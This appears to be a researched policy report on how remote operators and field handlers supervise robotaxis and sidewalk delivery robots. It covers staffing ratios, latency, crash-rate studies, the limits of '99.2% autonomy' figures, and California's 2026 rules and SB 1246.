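Another interviewee claimed that a good driver can work for 12 hours and enjoy it with a good interface, but will be exhausted after four with a poor interface and a lot of delay. This is plausible as a claim about comfort, but it is little evidence about safety, since people can feel fine while they are missing things. Laboratory research on vigilance gives no reason to think that anyone can watch reliably for 12 hours.

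One interviewee thought that one person usually supervised three robots and that Starship had reached about seven per person. Another's company had until recently used one person per robot. A third hoped that one operator would eventually handle 10 to 100 tasks at once. By the earlier estimate, a person who monitors seven robots by looking at each screen in turn has a 36% chance of looking at the right one during a three-second problem.

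Companies also divide the work differently. In some centers, an observer watches the robots but has no authority to intervene and must alert an operator, who works under a shift manager. In others, one person watches up to seven robots and handles any problems. Observers can concentrate on watching, but passing on an alert takes time. A person who does both jobs can act sooner but stops watching the other robots while helping one.

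Seven of the 15 interviewees named communication failures as a main obstacle. One described a puddle at an intersection where several robots stop at once. When their operators all open several cameras, the local network slows down and the video stutters. The queueing calculations for large fleets don't account for help becoming harder to give when several robots need it in the same place.

When remote help fails, the operator can send a field team to pick up a fallen robot, replace a battery or clear an obstacle. One interviewee complained that many operators do this before working through the checklist for the fault. The researchers suggest making the command to send a team harder to reach. This might save money when a robot is stuck on a lawn, but if it is blocking a curb ramp, the operator should send a team immediately and keep trying to move the robot until the team arrives.

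### Crossing the street

At a crossing, a robot moves from the slow traffic of the sidewalk into the fast traffic of the road. Operators take part in many crossings, sometimes because local rules require it. The Haifa interviewees described two methods: the operator drives the robot across, or the robot waits at the curb until the operator approves its plan to cross.

Before approving a crossing, the operator has to look well up the road. Suppose the decision and the connection take two seconds in total, and the robot then needs 5.4 seconds to cross a 12-meter street. A car at 50 km/h covers about 103 meters in those 7.4 seconds. Starship's sensors detect moving objects at 90 meters, so to approve the crossing safely, the operator must be able to rule out cars farther away than that, unless the robot can still stop or turn back.

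Drivers have trouble predicting what robots will do. One interviewee described robots that flash lights to signal a driver to let them cross. A few seconds pass before the robot sets off, so the driver may decide it isn't coming and start moving just as the robot does. The interviewee said this often ends in a collision, but gave no figures. The driver cannot make eye contact with a robot, and the remote operator may not have a clear enough picture to read the driver's face.

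Excessive caution causes trouble too. In one of the TikTok videos, three of five drivers stopped for a robot that showed no sign of crossing. In another, a robot stopped partway over a zebra crossing to let one vehicle pass and blocked a different car, whose driver shouted at it. Yu and colleagues also saw pedestrians try to guide waiting robots across, which kept the pedestrians near traffic longer than necessary.

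In Seoul, some robots could not cross at all because the pedestrian signal was too short for their speed. One Haifa interviewee noted that a robot that breaks down halfway across can stop all the traffic. This is much worse than the delay from waiting for a longer signal.

### Handlers who stay out of sight

Some robots that seem to travel alone have a person nearby. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) describes field handlers in Seoul who followed delivery robots in casual clothes and face masks to blend into the crowd. The paper appears to draw on the same two weeks of fieldwork as the walk-along study, so the two are not independent evidence.

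The handlers carried smartphones and controllers. They adjusted routes and speeds, fixed faults, manually drove the robots to their waiting places each morning and returned them for charging after 5 p.m. When a customer came to collect an order, the handlers hid in a nearby building and came out only if the customer had trouble. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy".

A handler who hides loses part of their advantage over a remote operator. In the business district, an employee usually monitored two to five robots at once from a distance. A handler 20 meters away needs about 13 seconds to reach a robot at a brisk walk, although the controller may be able to stop it sooner. A pedestrian whose path is blocked also can't ask for help from a handler who is pretending to be a passer-by.

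People who worked on the street learned to recognize the handlers. One building manager knew it was a test day whenever a young man followed the robot. Casual observers would not have recognized him as a handler, so a robot that appears unsupervised in a video may still have a handler nearby.

The robots also made work for people in shops. In the business district, an employee of the robot company moved each order from an indoor robot to an outdoor one. In the other district, shop staff had to go outside, load the robot and confirm this in a separate app. If they were slow to open the lid, the app kept beeping and then somebody called. One worker, alone at the counter, could not keep up with the alerts. Some shops stopped accepting robot orders at busy times.

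Shop staff do not supervise the robot, but when they are busy with customers, it has to wait on the sidewalk outside, at the time of day when the sidewalk is likely to be most crowded.

### Greater risks for disabled pedestrians

Most people can easily step around a robot, but it is harder for someone who uses a wheelchair or a cane, or who can't see the robot. One of the TikTok videos shows an older woman on a mobility scooter who had to stop and find a way around a robot, while a man on foot stepped into the roadway. A commenter asked why she couldn't give way.

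Robots have difficulty in some places that disabled people depend on. Cheon and Shin saw robots stall at sidewalk ramps and have trouble with tactile paving, the raised surface that guides blind pedestrians.

Starship's robots chirp when they are close to people, but Gehrke and colleagues warn that the chirp may come too late for a cyclist or wheelchair user moving faster than a pedestrian. A deaf person may not hear it.

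There is little direct evidence on how sidewalk robots affect disabled people. Weinberg and colleagues did no research specifically with disabled people and rarely saw any near the robots, but they interviewed one wheelchair user who had met a robot in a crosswalk. She rated it as very safe because it stopped and did not move again until she had gone. Her rating is fair with regard to collisions, but the same behavior would trap her if the robot stopped in her path and waited for her to move first.

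At public meetings during the pilot, members of Pittsburgh's task force on disabilities objected to a rule that gave companies up to an hour to move a scooter blocking the sidewalk. For a wheelchair user waiting in a crosswalk, even a minute would be too long, because the signal changes. How quickly a robot's operator needs to respond therefore depends on who is waiting, which the software may not be able to detect.

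### Four incidents in public

In 2019, a robot blocked a wheelchair user at a curb ramp in Pittsburgh. In Los Angeles, a robot got in the way of someone on a mobility scooter. A robot hit a bus shelter in Chicago in March 2026, and DoorDash's robot, Dot, ended up at a police scene in Arizona in June 2026. The field researchers did not investigate these incidents, although Weinberg and colleagues briefly mention a robot blocking a curb ramp during an earlier Pittsburgh pilot. In all four cases, it is unclear whether anyone was watching the robot, whether a remote operator was driving it, and how people at the scene could have reached an operator, though it is possible to work out who might have been able to help.

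The robot's low speed did not protect the wheelchair user at the Pittsburgh curb ramp. A robot waiting for traffic at a ramp may be working as designed, so its software may not report a problem. On a monitor's map, it looks like any other robot at a corner. The wheelchair user was best placed to notice the problem but probably least able to fix it. An operator watching the video could have backed the robot away, if the cameras showed the wheelchair user coming, and a passer-by could have dragged it aside.

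When a robot meets a mobility scooter, as in Los Angeles, each can repeatedly block the other as both try to get past. An operator who is already connected can stop the robot, but stopping it in a narrow gap may leave the scooter with nowhere to go. Reversing to a wider part of the sidewalk would be better. A handler walking close behind could do this sooner than a remote operator who first had to work out the scene.

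The bus shelter in the Chicago collision was stationary, so a person watching the right screen should have had some warning. An investigator would first need to establish whether the software or a remote driver was in control, because the remedy depends on it. If the software was driving and failed to detect the shelter, perhaps because of glass walls, it would not have requested help, and event-driven support could not have prevented the collision. The remedy would then be better detection. If a remote driver was steering, delay or a poor camera view may have contributed, and the remedy would be better remote driving.

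Police scenes are difficult for software because it has to interpret tape and an officer's gestures as well as detect where they are. Yu and colleagues cite a widely shared video from September 2022 in which a delivery robot went past police tape into a crime scene. An operator who looked at the camera image would probably understand such a scene at once, but the robot may not request help if the path beyond the tape seems clear. A police officer can stop many robots by standing in front of them, but still needs somebody to make them leave.

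During the 2021 Pittsburgh pilot, it could be hard to reach someone responsible for a robot. Each robot carried a QR code, but people had to stand directly over the robot to scan it, and the code led to a city web page about the pilot. Weinberg and colleagues never saw anyone use it. Residents reported incidents by calling 911 or 311, the city's line for complaints. The Haifa interviewees described microphones and speakers that let operators talk to people around a robot, but these are useful only once an operator has connected.

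A button on the robot that calls an operator would let people on the street report problems that the software has missed. It could help a police officer, or a wheelchair user if it is within reach and somebody answers within seconds. Children would press it for fun, so the company would have to pay people to answer many false calls.

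## What company records show about the human contribution

A company that runs automated cars or delivery robots can log every request for help, who answered it, how quickly, and what happened next. Researchers could use these logs to settle many questions that crash investigations and field studies leave open. Companies publish only a few summary figures from them, mainly how many people are on duty, how much of the driving the software does alone, and how often cars crash.

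### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Roughly half worked in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. The 70 included a US team that dealt with crashes and emergency services.

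This works out at about 43 cars per agent. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* described the 70 agents as people who "oversee" the fleet, but 70 people can't be watching all of its cars. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour across the fleet. If a car in service averages 15 mph including stops, about 1,600 cars were driving at any moment. Participants in the Coventry experiments could handle roughly five cars each, so watching all 1,600 would take about 320 people.

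In a review of operations centers for the US research organization MITRE, Rudin and colleagues distinguish two ways of matching people to vehicles. In an assignment-based center, each person must stay aware of a fixed set of vehicles. In a queue-based center, each request goes to the next free person. Waymo's description fits the queue-based model. A ratio of 43 vehicles per person would be alarming in an assignment-based center, but in a queue it mostly affects how long cars wait.

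The staffing figure does limit how much help the cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Divided among 400,000 rides, that is at most 1.8 minutes of human attention per ride, or about 11 seconds per mile. The real figure must be lower, because agents need some idle time to keep the queue short and some of them have other duties. If a request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, the agents can handle at most 1.4 million a week, or one every 2.8 miles, and they may handle far fewer.

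Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026, and the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo could probably manage with fewer, since a larger pool of agents absorbs random peaks in demand better. But if Waymo announces a ratio of 100 cars per agent, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the cars need less help or wait longer for it.

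### What the latency figures can show

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how long a signal takes to travel between a vehicle and its remote assistant.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms | not listed |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not listed |
| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 ms | not listed |
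| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | not listed |
| Zoox | not listed | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | no figure | no figure |

The typical figures are not strictly comparable, because Waymo gave medians and others gave averages. They are also a poor guide to the worst cases. May Mobility's typical connection is among the fastest, but its worst case is about four times as slow.

Markey's office sees the spread as a sign of serious risk and cites the finding that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous latency for remote assistance. A short delay makes little difference to a stopped car, and according to Rudin and colleagues, developers have indicated that assistance so far takes place only while the vehicle is completely stopped. Waymo is at least a partial exception, because its cars can send a request while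 moving. At 30 mph, a car travels 3.4 meters in the 250 milliseconds its signal takes to reach an agent abroad.

Tesla gave Markey no figure for its latency, which would be the most useful to know because its staff sometimes steer cars remotely. At Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, a car would travel 1.3 meters during a 300-millisecond delay.

### The number that all seven companies withheld

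None of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often its staff help its cars. The office concluded that the companies were hiding how autonomous the cars are.

Rudin and colleagues give a reason not to judge companies by their number of requests. Suppose a parked truck blocks a two-lane road, and a car has to cross a double yellow line to get past. One company requires its cars to get permission from a remote assistant. Another has tested the maneuver thoroughly and lets its cars proceed without asking. The first company could record far more requests even if the cars and outcomes were identical. It may also run the safer service, because it is more cautious about what its cars may do without permission.

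The argument suits the industry partners who worked with MITRE on the review, but it is right about rankings. If regulators rewarded companies for few requests, the easiest way for companies to improve their ranking would be to make cars send fewer requests. That is a reason to publish the count with an explanation of what triggers a request, rather than keep it secret.

The count is also needed to estimate how much harm wrong answers could do. If Waymo's agents answered 1% of requests wrongly, they would give 14,000 wrong answers a week at the upper limit of 1.4 million requests, or 400 a week at one request per 100 miles. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, and the software would reject some. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But his report gives no figures on how often they have done so, and a Waymo car accepted the wrong answer about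 the school bus in Austin.

### What a low crash rate measures

Waymo has the best documented crash record of any robotaxi company. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the most thorough independent study, compared crashes of Level 4 vehicles with those of human drivers in the same places. The main difficulty was that automated vehicle companies had to report even minor scrapes to the federal government, while ordinary drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police.

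ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes how researchers analyzed 736 reported crashes from 2021 through 2024. They removed duplicates and cases in which the automation was off or there was no collision. They then estimated which of the remaining crashes a human driver would probably have reported. These made up 22% of the original 736, and 89 of them involved Waymo.

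Sixty-four of the 89 crashes happened with no safety driver, over almost 50 million miles. That rate, 1.28 crashes per million miles, is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Because 64 crashes is a small sample, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent than for human drivers.

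The result varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives Waymo a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or less would have changed the result greatly. The study also left out freeways, and its human drivers include people who were drunk or half asleep, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

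Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. They show 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies that about three occurred when about 58 would have been expected. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, a Czech report on the data, adds that injury crashes of all kinds were 82% less frequent. It also notes that Waymo did the calculation itself, that its cities get almost no snow, and that the comparison can't adjust for every difference, such as time of day.

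The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers over 56 million miles. It found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The three analyses' results agree in direction, but they are not independent confirmations because they draw on overlapping data.

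Together they are strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers do on the same kinds of street. "Driverless" in these studies means that nobody sat in the driver's seat, but remote agents could still help the cars on every mile. The studies can't show how much of the lower crash rate is due to those agents, because it reflects the software and the people together.

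The 25 other Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened while someone was supervising the automation. If Waymo also published the mileage for supervised drives, researchers could compare crash rates with and without a safety driver. The comparison could still easily mislead, because companies tend to use safety drivers where the software is new or the city is unfamiliar, so supervised cars might crash more often even if their drivers prevented many crashes.

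ConsumerAffairs notes that only Waymo volunteered its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Their data also end before Tesla's robotaxi service began. A crash rate for Tesla would be harder to interpret while safety monitors ride in some of its cars, because a low rate could mean that the software is good or that the monitors often stop the car in time. Tesla would have to report separate mileage for cars with a monitor, cars without one and cars driven remotely. A fair comparison with human drivers would also have to cover the same streets at the same hours, because a service that avoids difficult roads will look good against a citywide average.

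### What 99.2% of the distance leaves out

Sidewalk robot companies prefer to publish the share of distance that their robots cover without help. Baemin, a South Korean delivery platform, announced on December 2, 2026 that its robots in the Gangnam district of Seoul travel 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. The Korea Times reported this as a share of journeys in its headline, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, but a robot can travel 99.2% of its distance alone and still need help on every journey.

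The longest delivery Baemin offered in August 2026 was 2 km, according to Asia Today's *배민, 배달 로봇 딜리 신모델 B마트 배달 현장 투입*. The remaining 0.8% of that trip is 16 meters. The fleet covers more than 7,000 km a month, and 0.8% of that is about 56 km. The number of interventions depends on how far the robot travels during each one.

| Distance per intervention | Interventions per month | Interventions per 2 km trip |
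|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 11,200 | 3.2 |
| 16 m | 3,500 | 1 |
| 50 m | 1,120 | 0.3 |

All three rows give exactly 99.2%, although the first operator is ten times as busy as the last.

The figure also doesn't show where people take control. The company could truthfully describe the 2 km trip as 99.2% autonomous wherever the 16 meters of human control occurred. Suppose the route crosses four streets, each 12 meters wide, for a total of 48 meters, or 2.4% of the route. If all 16 meters of human control are at crossings, a person is in charge for a third of the crossing distance. If crossings also carry 90% of the risk of serious injury, that person is in charge for 30% of the total risk.

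Human involvement can also be overstated. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) claims in its headline that staff steer Baemin's robot through every crosswalk. This is unlikely, because the robot crosses a nine-lane road (김, 2026, *9차선 건넌 배달로봇, 그보다 더 어려운 ‘사회적 문턱’ 넘기*). At three meters per lane, staff would have to steer it 27 meters to cross that road, well over their average for an entire 2 km trip.

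Staff could still be approving every crossing. If Baemin counts only the meters that a person steers, its figure would not change when a robot waits at the curb for permission and then crosses by itself, even though a person made the most dangerous decision of the trip. The share of distance is therefore least informative about remote assistance, which often happens while the machine is standing still.

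Starship's claim of over 99% autonomy has the same weakness. If the figure referred to trips, fewer than one delivery in a hundred would need any help, but if it referred to distance, every delivery might still need some.

### From three robots per operator to more than twenty

When Baemin's delivery robot service began in February 2025, one operator had to watch two or three robots continuously. The system now passes on only the situations that call for remote action, and one person can manage more than 20 robots, according to *배민 배달로봇 ‘딜리’ 상용화 2년…99.2% 스스로 달린다* in the Korean newspaper 세계일보. The two ratios describe different jobs because Baemin has replaced remote monitoring with event-driven support, so the higher ratio doesn't show that one person can continuously watch 20 robots.

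The new ratio is also less impressive than it sounds, because the local fleet has only a little over 20 robots. They operate 14 hours a day and cover about 7,000 km a month, or 17 km an hour for the fleet combined. If a traveling robot averages 5 km/h including waits at crossings, only three or four are moving at a typical time. The others are presumably charging, loading or waiting for an order. For much of the day, one operator could watch all the moving robots without going far beyond the old ratio, though busy hours would be harder.

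The Korea Times also reports that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. Better software surely explains some of the drop. The robots now update their maps with construction work and other changes they encounter on deliveries, and complete longer trips in less time.

But people who stop watching also stop intervening on their own initiative. An operator watching two or three robots may have stepped in whenever one hesitated, much as the Coventry participants did with three cars, and losing those interventions would do no harm. The same operator may also have noticed a robot edging toward a curb it had failed to detect, which nobody would notice now. Losing either kind of intervention lowers the recorded total, so Baemin would have to compare falls, near misses and blocked paths before and after the change to tell whether it lost useful ones.

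Baemin's accident record covers too little distance to establish how often its robots have accidents. In January 2026, Baemin told 김 that its robots had caused no accidents, although a passing vehicle had hit one. Even 100,000 km without an accident would be statistically consistent with a true rate of up to 30 per million km. Waymo has about 0.42 injury crashes per million km, counting those where another party was at fault. Baemin doesn't count the collision it blames on someone else, which is the kind most likely to happen while a robot crosses a street.

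### Fewer interventions per mile or per hour?

Serve Robotics announced in the same week that a new AI model had cut human interventions by a third and raised its robots' speed by more than 50% in crowded places. Serve's staff watch deliveries remotely and step in when a robot meets a complicated obstacle or a safety problem, according to Boursorama's *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*, a translated Reuters report.

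Whether the reduction is per mile or per hour makes a large difference. Suppose a robot in a crowded area used to travel 2 miles an hour and needed three interventions per mile, or six an hour. It now travels 3 miles an hour. If interventions have fallen by a third per mile, it needs two per mile, which is still six an hour. The supervisor has as much to do as before, with a faster robot. If interventions have fallen by a third per hour, the robot needs four an hour, or about 1.3 per mile, which is a much bigger improvement in the software. Serve benefits either way, because the robot delivers more meals for the same amount of supervision.

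A low intervention count can even be a sign of failure. In *CostNav*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) ran seven navigation programs on a simulated delivery robot, with 100 deliveries each. Depending on the program, the robot tipped over or collided badly enough to need a person to recover it on 9% to 36% of deliveries. The program with the lowest rate barely moved the robot and ran out of time on the other 91% of its deliveries. The program that completed the most deliveries on time and undamaged, 70%, needed physical help on 20%. Commercial robots do far better than these research programs, but intervention figures mean little without the number of completed deliveries.

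### How to tell the people from the software

Human supervisors prevent some crashes that the software would have had alone, but they also cause some, so Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles could result from very different numbers of crashes prevented and caused. The figures below are invented, except for the total.

| | Software alone | Prevented by people | Caused by people | Total |
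|---|---|---|---|---|
| People make no difference | 1.28 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |
| People help a great deal | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| People do slight harm | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.28 |

More miles would make the total more precise but would not help anyone choose between the rows.

"Software alone" also needs a definition, because a car that gets no answer from an agent might wait until the road clears or act on its best guess. If it waits, removing the agents may hardly change the crash rate but would leave many more cars blocking streets. In that case, the agents' main contribution is to keep traffic moving, which would show up in how long cars stand still.

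Rudin and colleagues propose ten measures for operations centers, some of which would help. One is how long a car stays in the road after stopping unexpectedly, which shows the effect of slow answers. They prefer the distribution of these times to a count of stops longer than two minutes, because the distribution gives more insight and needs no fixed threshold. Other measures are how often a company has to send a crew to recover a vehicle, and how often emergency responders have to change their route or their work at a scene because of an automated vehicle.

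The most revealing of the ten may be the number of times remote staff order a car to stop. Rudin and colleagues explain that these orders often follow unsafe or unexpected behavior by the car. The orders are therefore among the few records of people catching something the software did not flag.

None of the ten measures counts wrong answers that did no damage, or advice that the software rejected. Both would be worth adding. A company could estimate how many harmless wrong answers there were by giving a random sample of past requests to experienced reviewers, without showing them the original answers. If reviewers disagreed with 30 of 3,000 answers, the error rate would be about 1%, and the company could see which kinds of question caused the mistakes. The rejected advice would show how many of these errors the software catches. Publishing only the rejections would be misleading, since a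 high number could mean careless agents or overcautious software.

Companies should also disclose who was in control during each incident. Serve has done this at least once. After one of its robots repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter in Los Angeles, the company said nobody had been driving the robot remotely, according to Rojas. Serve blamed the system meant to predict where pedestrians will go and yield to them. If Serve is right, better remote driving would not have prevented the incident, though a person watching might have.

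The most direct test would be to run some cars with remote help and some without, and compare their crashes. If remote help prevents a tenth of Waymo's crashes, the company would need about two billion miles, split between the two groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the pace of February 2026, that would take ten years, which is far too long. The test would also mean withholding help from half the fleet, which few cities would accept.

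Comparing decisions is much faster than comparing crashes. Before an agent replies, the software could record what it would do on its own. Where the agent and the software disagree, reviewers could judge which choice was better. Waymo could do this well because its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. In each of those cases, the company can check whether the agent's answer would have been better or worse than what the car did. The test puts nobody at risk, and a fleet that sends thousands of requests a week would produce useful results within months.

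A robotaxi company could also check whether cars stand still longer, or agents make more mistakes, on shifts with more cars per agent. It would have to account for rain, rush hour and other conditions that make a shift busy. Rudin and colleagues cite a similar study of hospital staffing, which looked at ratios from four to eight patients per nurse and found the highest mortality, and the lowest cost, at eight.

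Some companies may not yet have the data for any of this. Rudin and colleagues, who visited two operations centers and drew on staff experience at others, found that developers often build remote assistance tools first and think about measurement later. Companies that did this may be unable to work out how often their agents were wrong last year, even if a regulator orders them to.

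## What the law requires of the human supervisor

Most rules so far cover who the supervisor is and whether that person can stop the vehicle, but few address whether the person will notice a problem or have enough time and attention to judge it. Lawmakers could require companies to publish figures they now keep private, and could set standards for the people who support the machines.

### Three roles in California

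California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles on April 28, 2026. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* distinguishes test drivers, who are safety drivers, from remote drivers and remote assistants. The rules for remote staff apply to both testing and commercial service.

| | Test driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV permit for the person | Yes | Yes | No |
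| Driver's license | Held for three years, with a good record | Held for three years, with a good record | Any valid license |
| Training | Company course | Company certificate for each task | Company certificate for each type of request |
| Company must assess fatigue | No | Yes | No |
| Limit on working hours | Trucks only | Trucks only | No |

A good record means at most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash in the past three years, and no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten.

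The rules are strictest for people who handle the controls, although an assistant can do just as much harm. A person needs a state permit and a good driving record to slowly steer an empty car off a curb, but only a valid license and a certificate from the company to tell a car that a school bus is not loading children.

The test driver's duty is loosely worded. The driver must have situational awareness or be actively monitoring the vehicle and able to take over. But a person can monitor without understanding what is about to happen, as the drivers on the Swedish test track did when they watched the road and still hit the object. Companies must match a driver's training to the technical maturity of the software. This requirement could help if companies used the training to prepare drivers for long periods without failures. The rules for test drivers do not require a second person in the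 car or a camera that checks where the driver is looking, although Uber added both after the Tempe crash.

California's rules cover authority better than the other conditions. Remote drivers and remote assistants must both be able to stop a vehicle in its path and keep it there. This would help when a car is about to move and shouldn't, if someone is connected in time. In the San Francisco dragging, the car moved off before anyone was connected, and the rules for remote staff do not require a car to wait for a human supervisor after a collision.

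### Time, delay and fatigue

California sets no latency limit, but a company that wants to run driverless cars must tell the DMV its average and maximum latency, and how it tested that its operations can handle those delays. It must also describe what triggers a request for help and how quickly staff respond. This is more than most companies told Senator Markey. It is sensible not to set a single limit, because delay matters far more in remote driving than in remote assistance.

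Since July 1, 2026, California has required companies that operate automated cars to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco power failure of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

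The person who answers must also have situational awareness of the vehicle, which is much harder to guarantee. With event-driven support, that person has not been following the car, and in the field trials described earlier, understanding the situation could take several times as long as the 30 seconds allowed for answering. A company could therefore answer every call on time with people who don't yet know what is in front of the car. Inspectors could check for this by calling about a particular car and asking what is blocking it.

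The law does less to address fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the California State Assembly notes that remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit. A taxi driver in California must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day. The truck limit is designed to prevent exhaustion and does little to maintain vigilance, which can decline within half an hour. Assistants have neither an hours limit nor a required fatigue assessment, which is a strange omission given that they answer safety questions around the clock.

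### A staffing ratio that lawmakers dropped

In 2026, California's legislature came close to limiting how many cars one remote worker could support. The first version of Senate Bill 1246 required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three robotaxis, according to a California Legislature analysis. An amendment changed this to one for every five. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30. *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (Legal 500, 2026), a summary of the final law by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists no ratio.

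Waymo had about 70 people on duty for its fleet of 3,000 cars. It would have needed 1,000 under a ratio of one person to three cars, or 600 under one to five. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill treated remote drivers and assistants alike, although their jobs differ greatly, and ignored how often cars need help.

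The objection is right for an ordinary day. The Coventry experiments support roughly one person for every five cars when people watch continuously, which Waymo's assistants don't do. In the earlier queueing example, a fleet of this size kept only about 25 people busy, so nearly all of the 600 would be waiting and would likely become bored and inattentive.

In a citywide emergency, however, 600 people could simultaneously answer a surge of requests that would overwhelm a smaller staff. But a company can also get that protection by designing cars to leave the traffic lane before they ask for help, or by keeping extra staff on call. A limit on how long a car may block a lane while it waits for help would let the company choose the cheapest of these solutions.

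The final law instead makes a weaker demand, requiring companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This should keep the network from failing under load, but it won't shorten the queue if that maximum is the number of staff the company chooses to employ.

From July 1, 2028, SB 1246 requires companies to immediately dispatch a "local incident technician" when a car blocks traffic or an emergency official asks for one. The technician must be able to move the car by hand or tow it, much as a field handler retrieves a sidewalk robot. The first version of the bill gave technicians 10 minutes to arrive, and an amendment changed this to 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases. Holland & Knight's summary mentions no arrival deadline, but companies must record response times, and the DMV must publish quarterly statistics for each company.

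Cities will be able to seek up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. Most of the harm from a blocked street at a fire or a cardiac arrest would come well before then.

### Does it matter where the remote worker sits?

California requires remote workers to have a valid driver's license, but it doesn't have to be from a US state. The DMV told the legislature that a foreign license counts, so for now a company's workers may support cars in California from abroad, and even drive them.

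This is hard to reconcile with the stricter rules for remote drivers. Each driver must be enrolled in California's Employer Pull Notice program, which alerts employers to changes in a driver's state record but is unlikely to report a drunk-driving conviction in another country. The three-year record is also hard to check when a foreign agency keeps it.

From July 2028, SB 1246 requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a license valid in California. The Senate's version also applied the location rule to assistants, but Holland & Knight's summary of the final law mentions only remote drivers. If the summary is complete, Waymo can keep its assistants in the Philippines, because they do not drive remotely.

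Senator Markey's office (2026) found that Waymo was the only one of seven companies with assistants overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of them had no US driver's license. Local knowledge can matter, since many countries don't require traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus. But the assistant who got the school bus question wrong in Austin was in Michigan, where drivers learn the rule, so requiring assistants to be in the US would not have prevented the mistake. Distance adds only about a tenth of a second to Waymo's typical latency.

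The better argument for keeping assistants in the country is that investigators and courts can reach them, although the two Cruise assistants in Arizona never spoke to the company's outside investigators.

### What companies have to report

California used to require companies testing automated cars to report every disengagement, which meant each time the automation switched off because of a failure or because the driver had to take over for safety. The 2026 rules ended this requirement. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with serious ones. Companies must now report takeovers in response to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction that keeps the software from driving reliably.

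The old count was a poor way to rank companies, since a cautious driver made a company look bad, but the new one may leave out the takeovers that would show most clearly what a safety driver contributes. Suppose a test car detects a pedestrian, predicts her path wrongly and drives on, and the driver brakes in time. Because nothing broke and the software ran as designed, the company could argue that it had no malfunction to report, even though the driver may have saved a life.

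Companies must also report immobilizations, including how long the car stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. A stop in a traffic lane counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. If a car waits 20 minutes for an assistant's answer and then continues by itself, the stop does not count. Many of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the power failure may fall outside the definition because the cars eventually finished their trips.

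The new reports mainly cover immobilizations, system failures, hard braking during tests, crashes and mileage. None of these shows how often cars signaled for help, the figure that all seven companies withheld from Markey.

The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also limit a company's fleet size, area or hours, or require a test driver or other staff in the car. Putting a person back in the car would probably work best soon after a failure, while everyone remembers it. It would do less after months without another failure, when the company would be most likely to ask the DMV to lift the requirement.

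### Bills in Congress

Markey announced in March 2026 that he was working on a bill to set standards for the location and qualifications of remote assistants, for latency and for reporting, but he does not appear to have introduced it. He argues in his full report that a driverless car needs far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a person at the wheel. Stricter rules for assistants make sense for errors that lead the car to request help, but they would not help with errors the car does not detect.

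An earlier bill by Senator Markey, the AV Safety Data Act, would fill part of the gap in California's reports. It would require companies to report their mileage and unplanned stoppages, according to his office. He introduced it in January 2026, a few days before he began the investigation.

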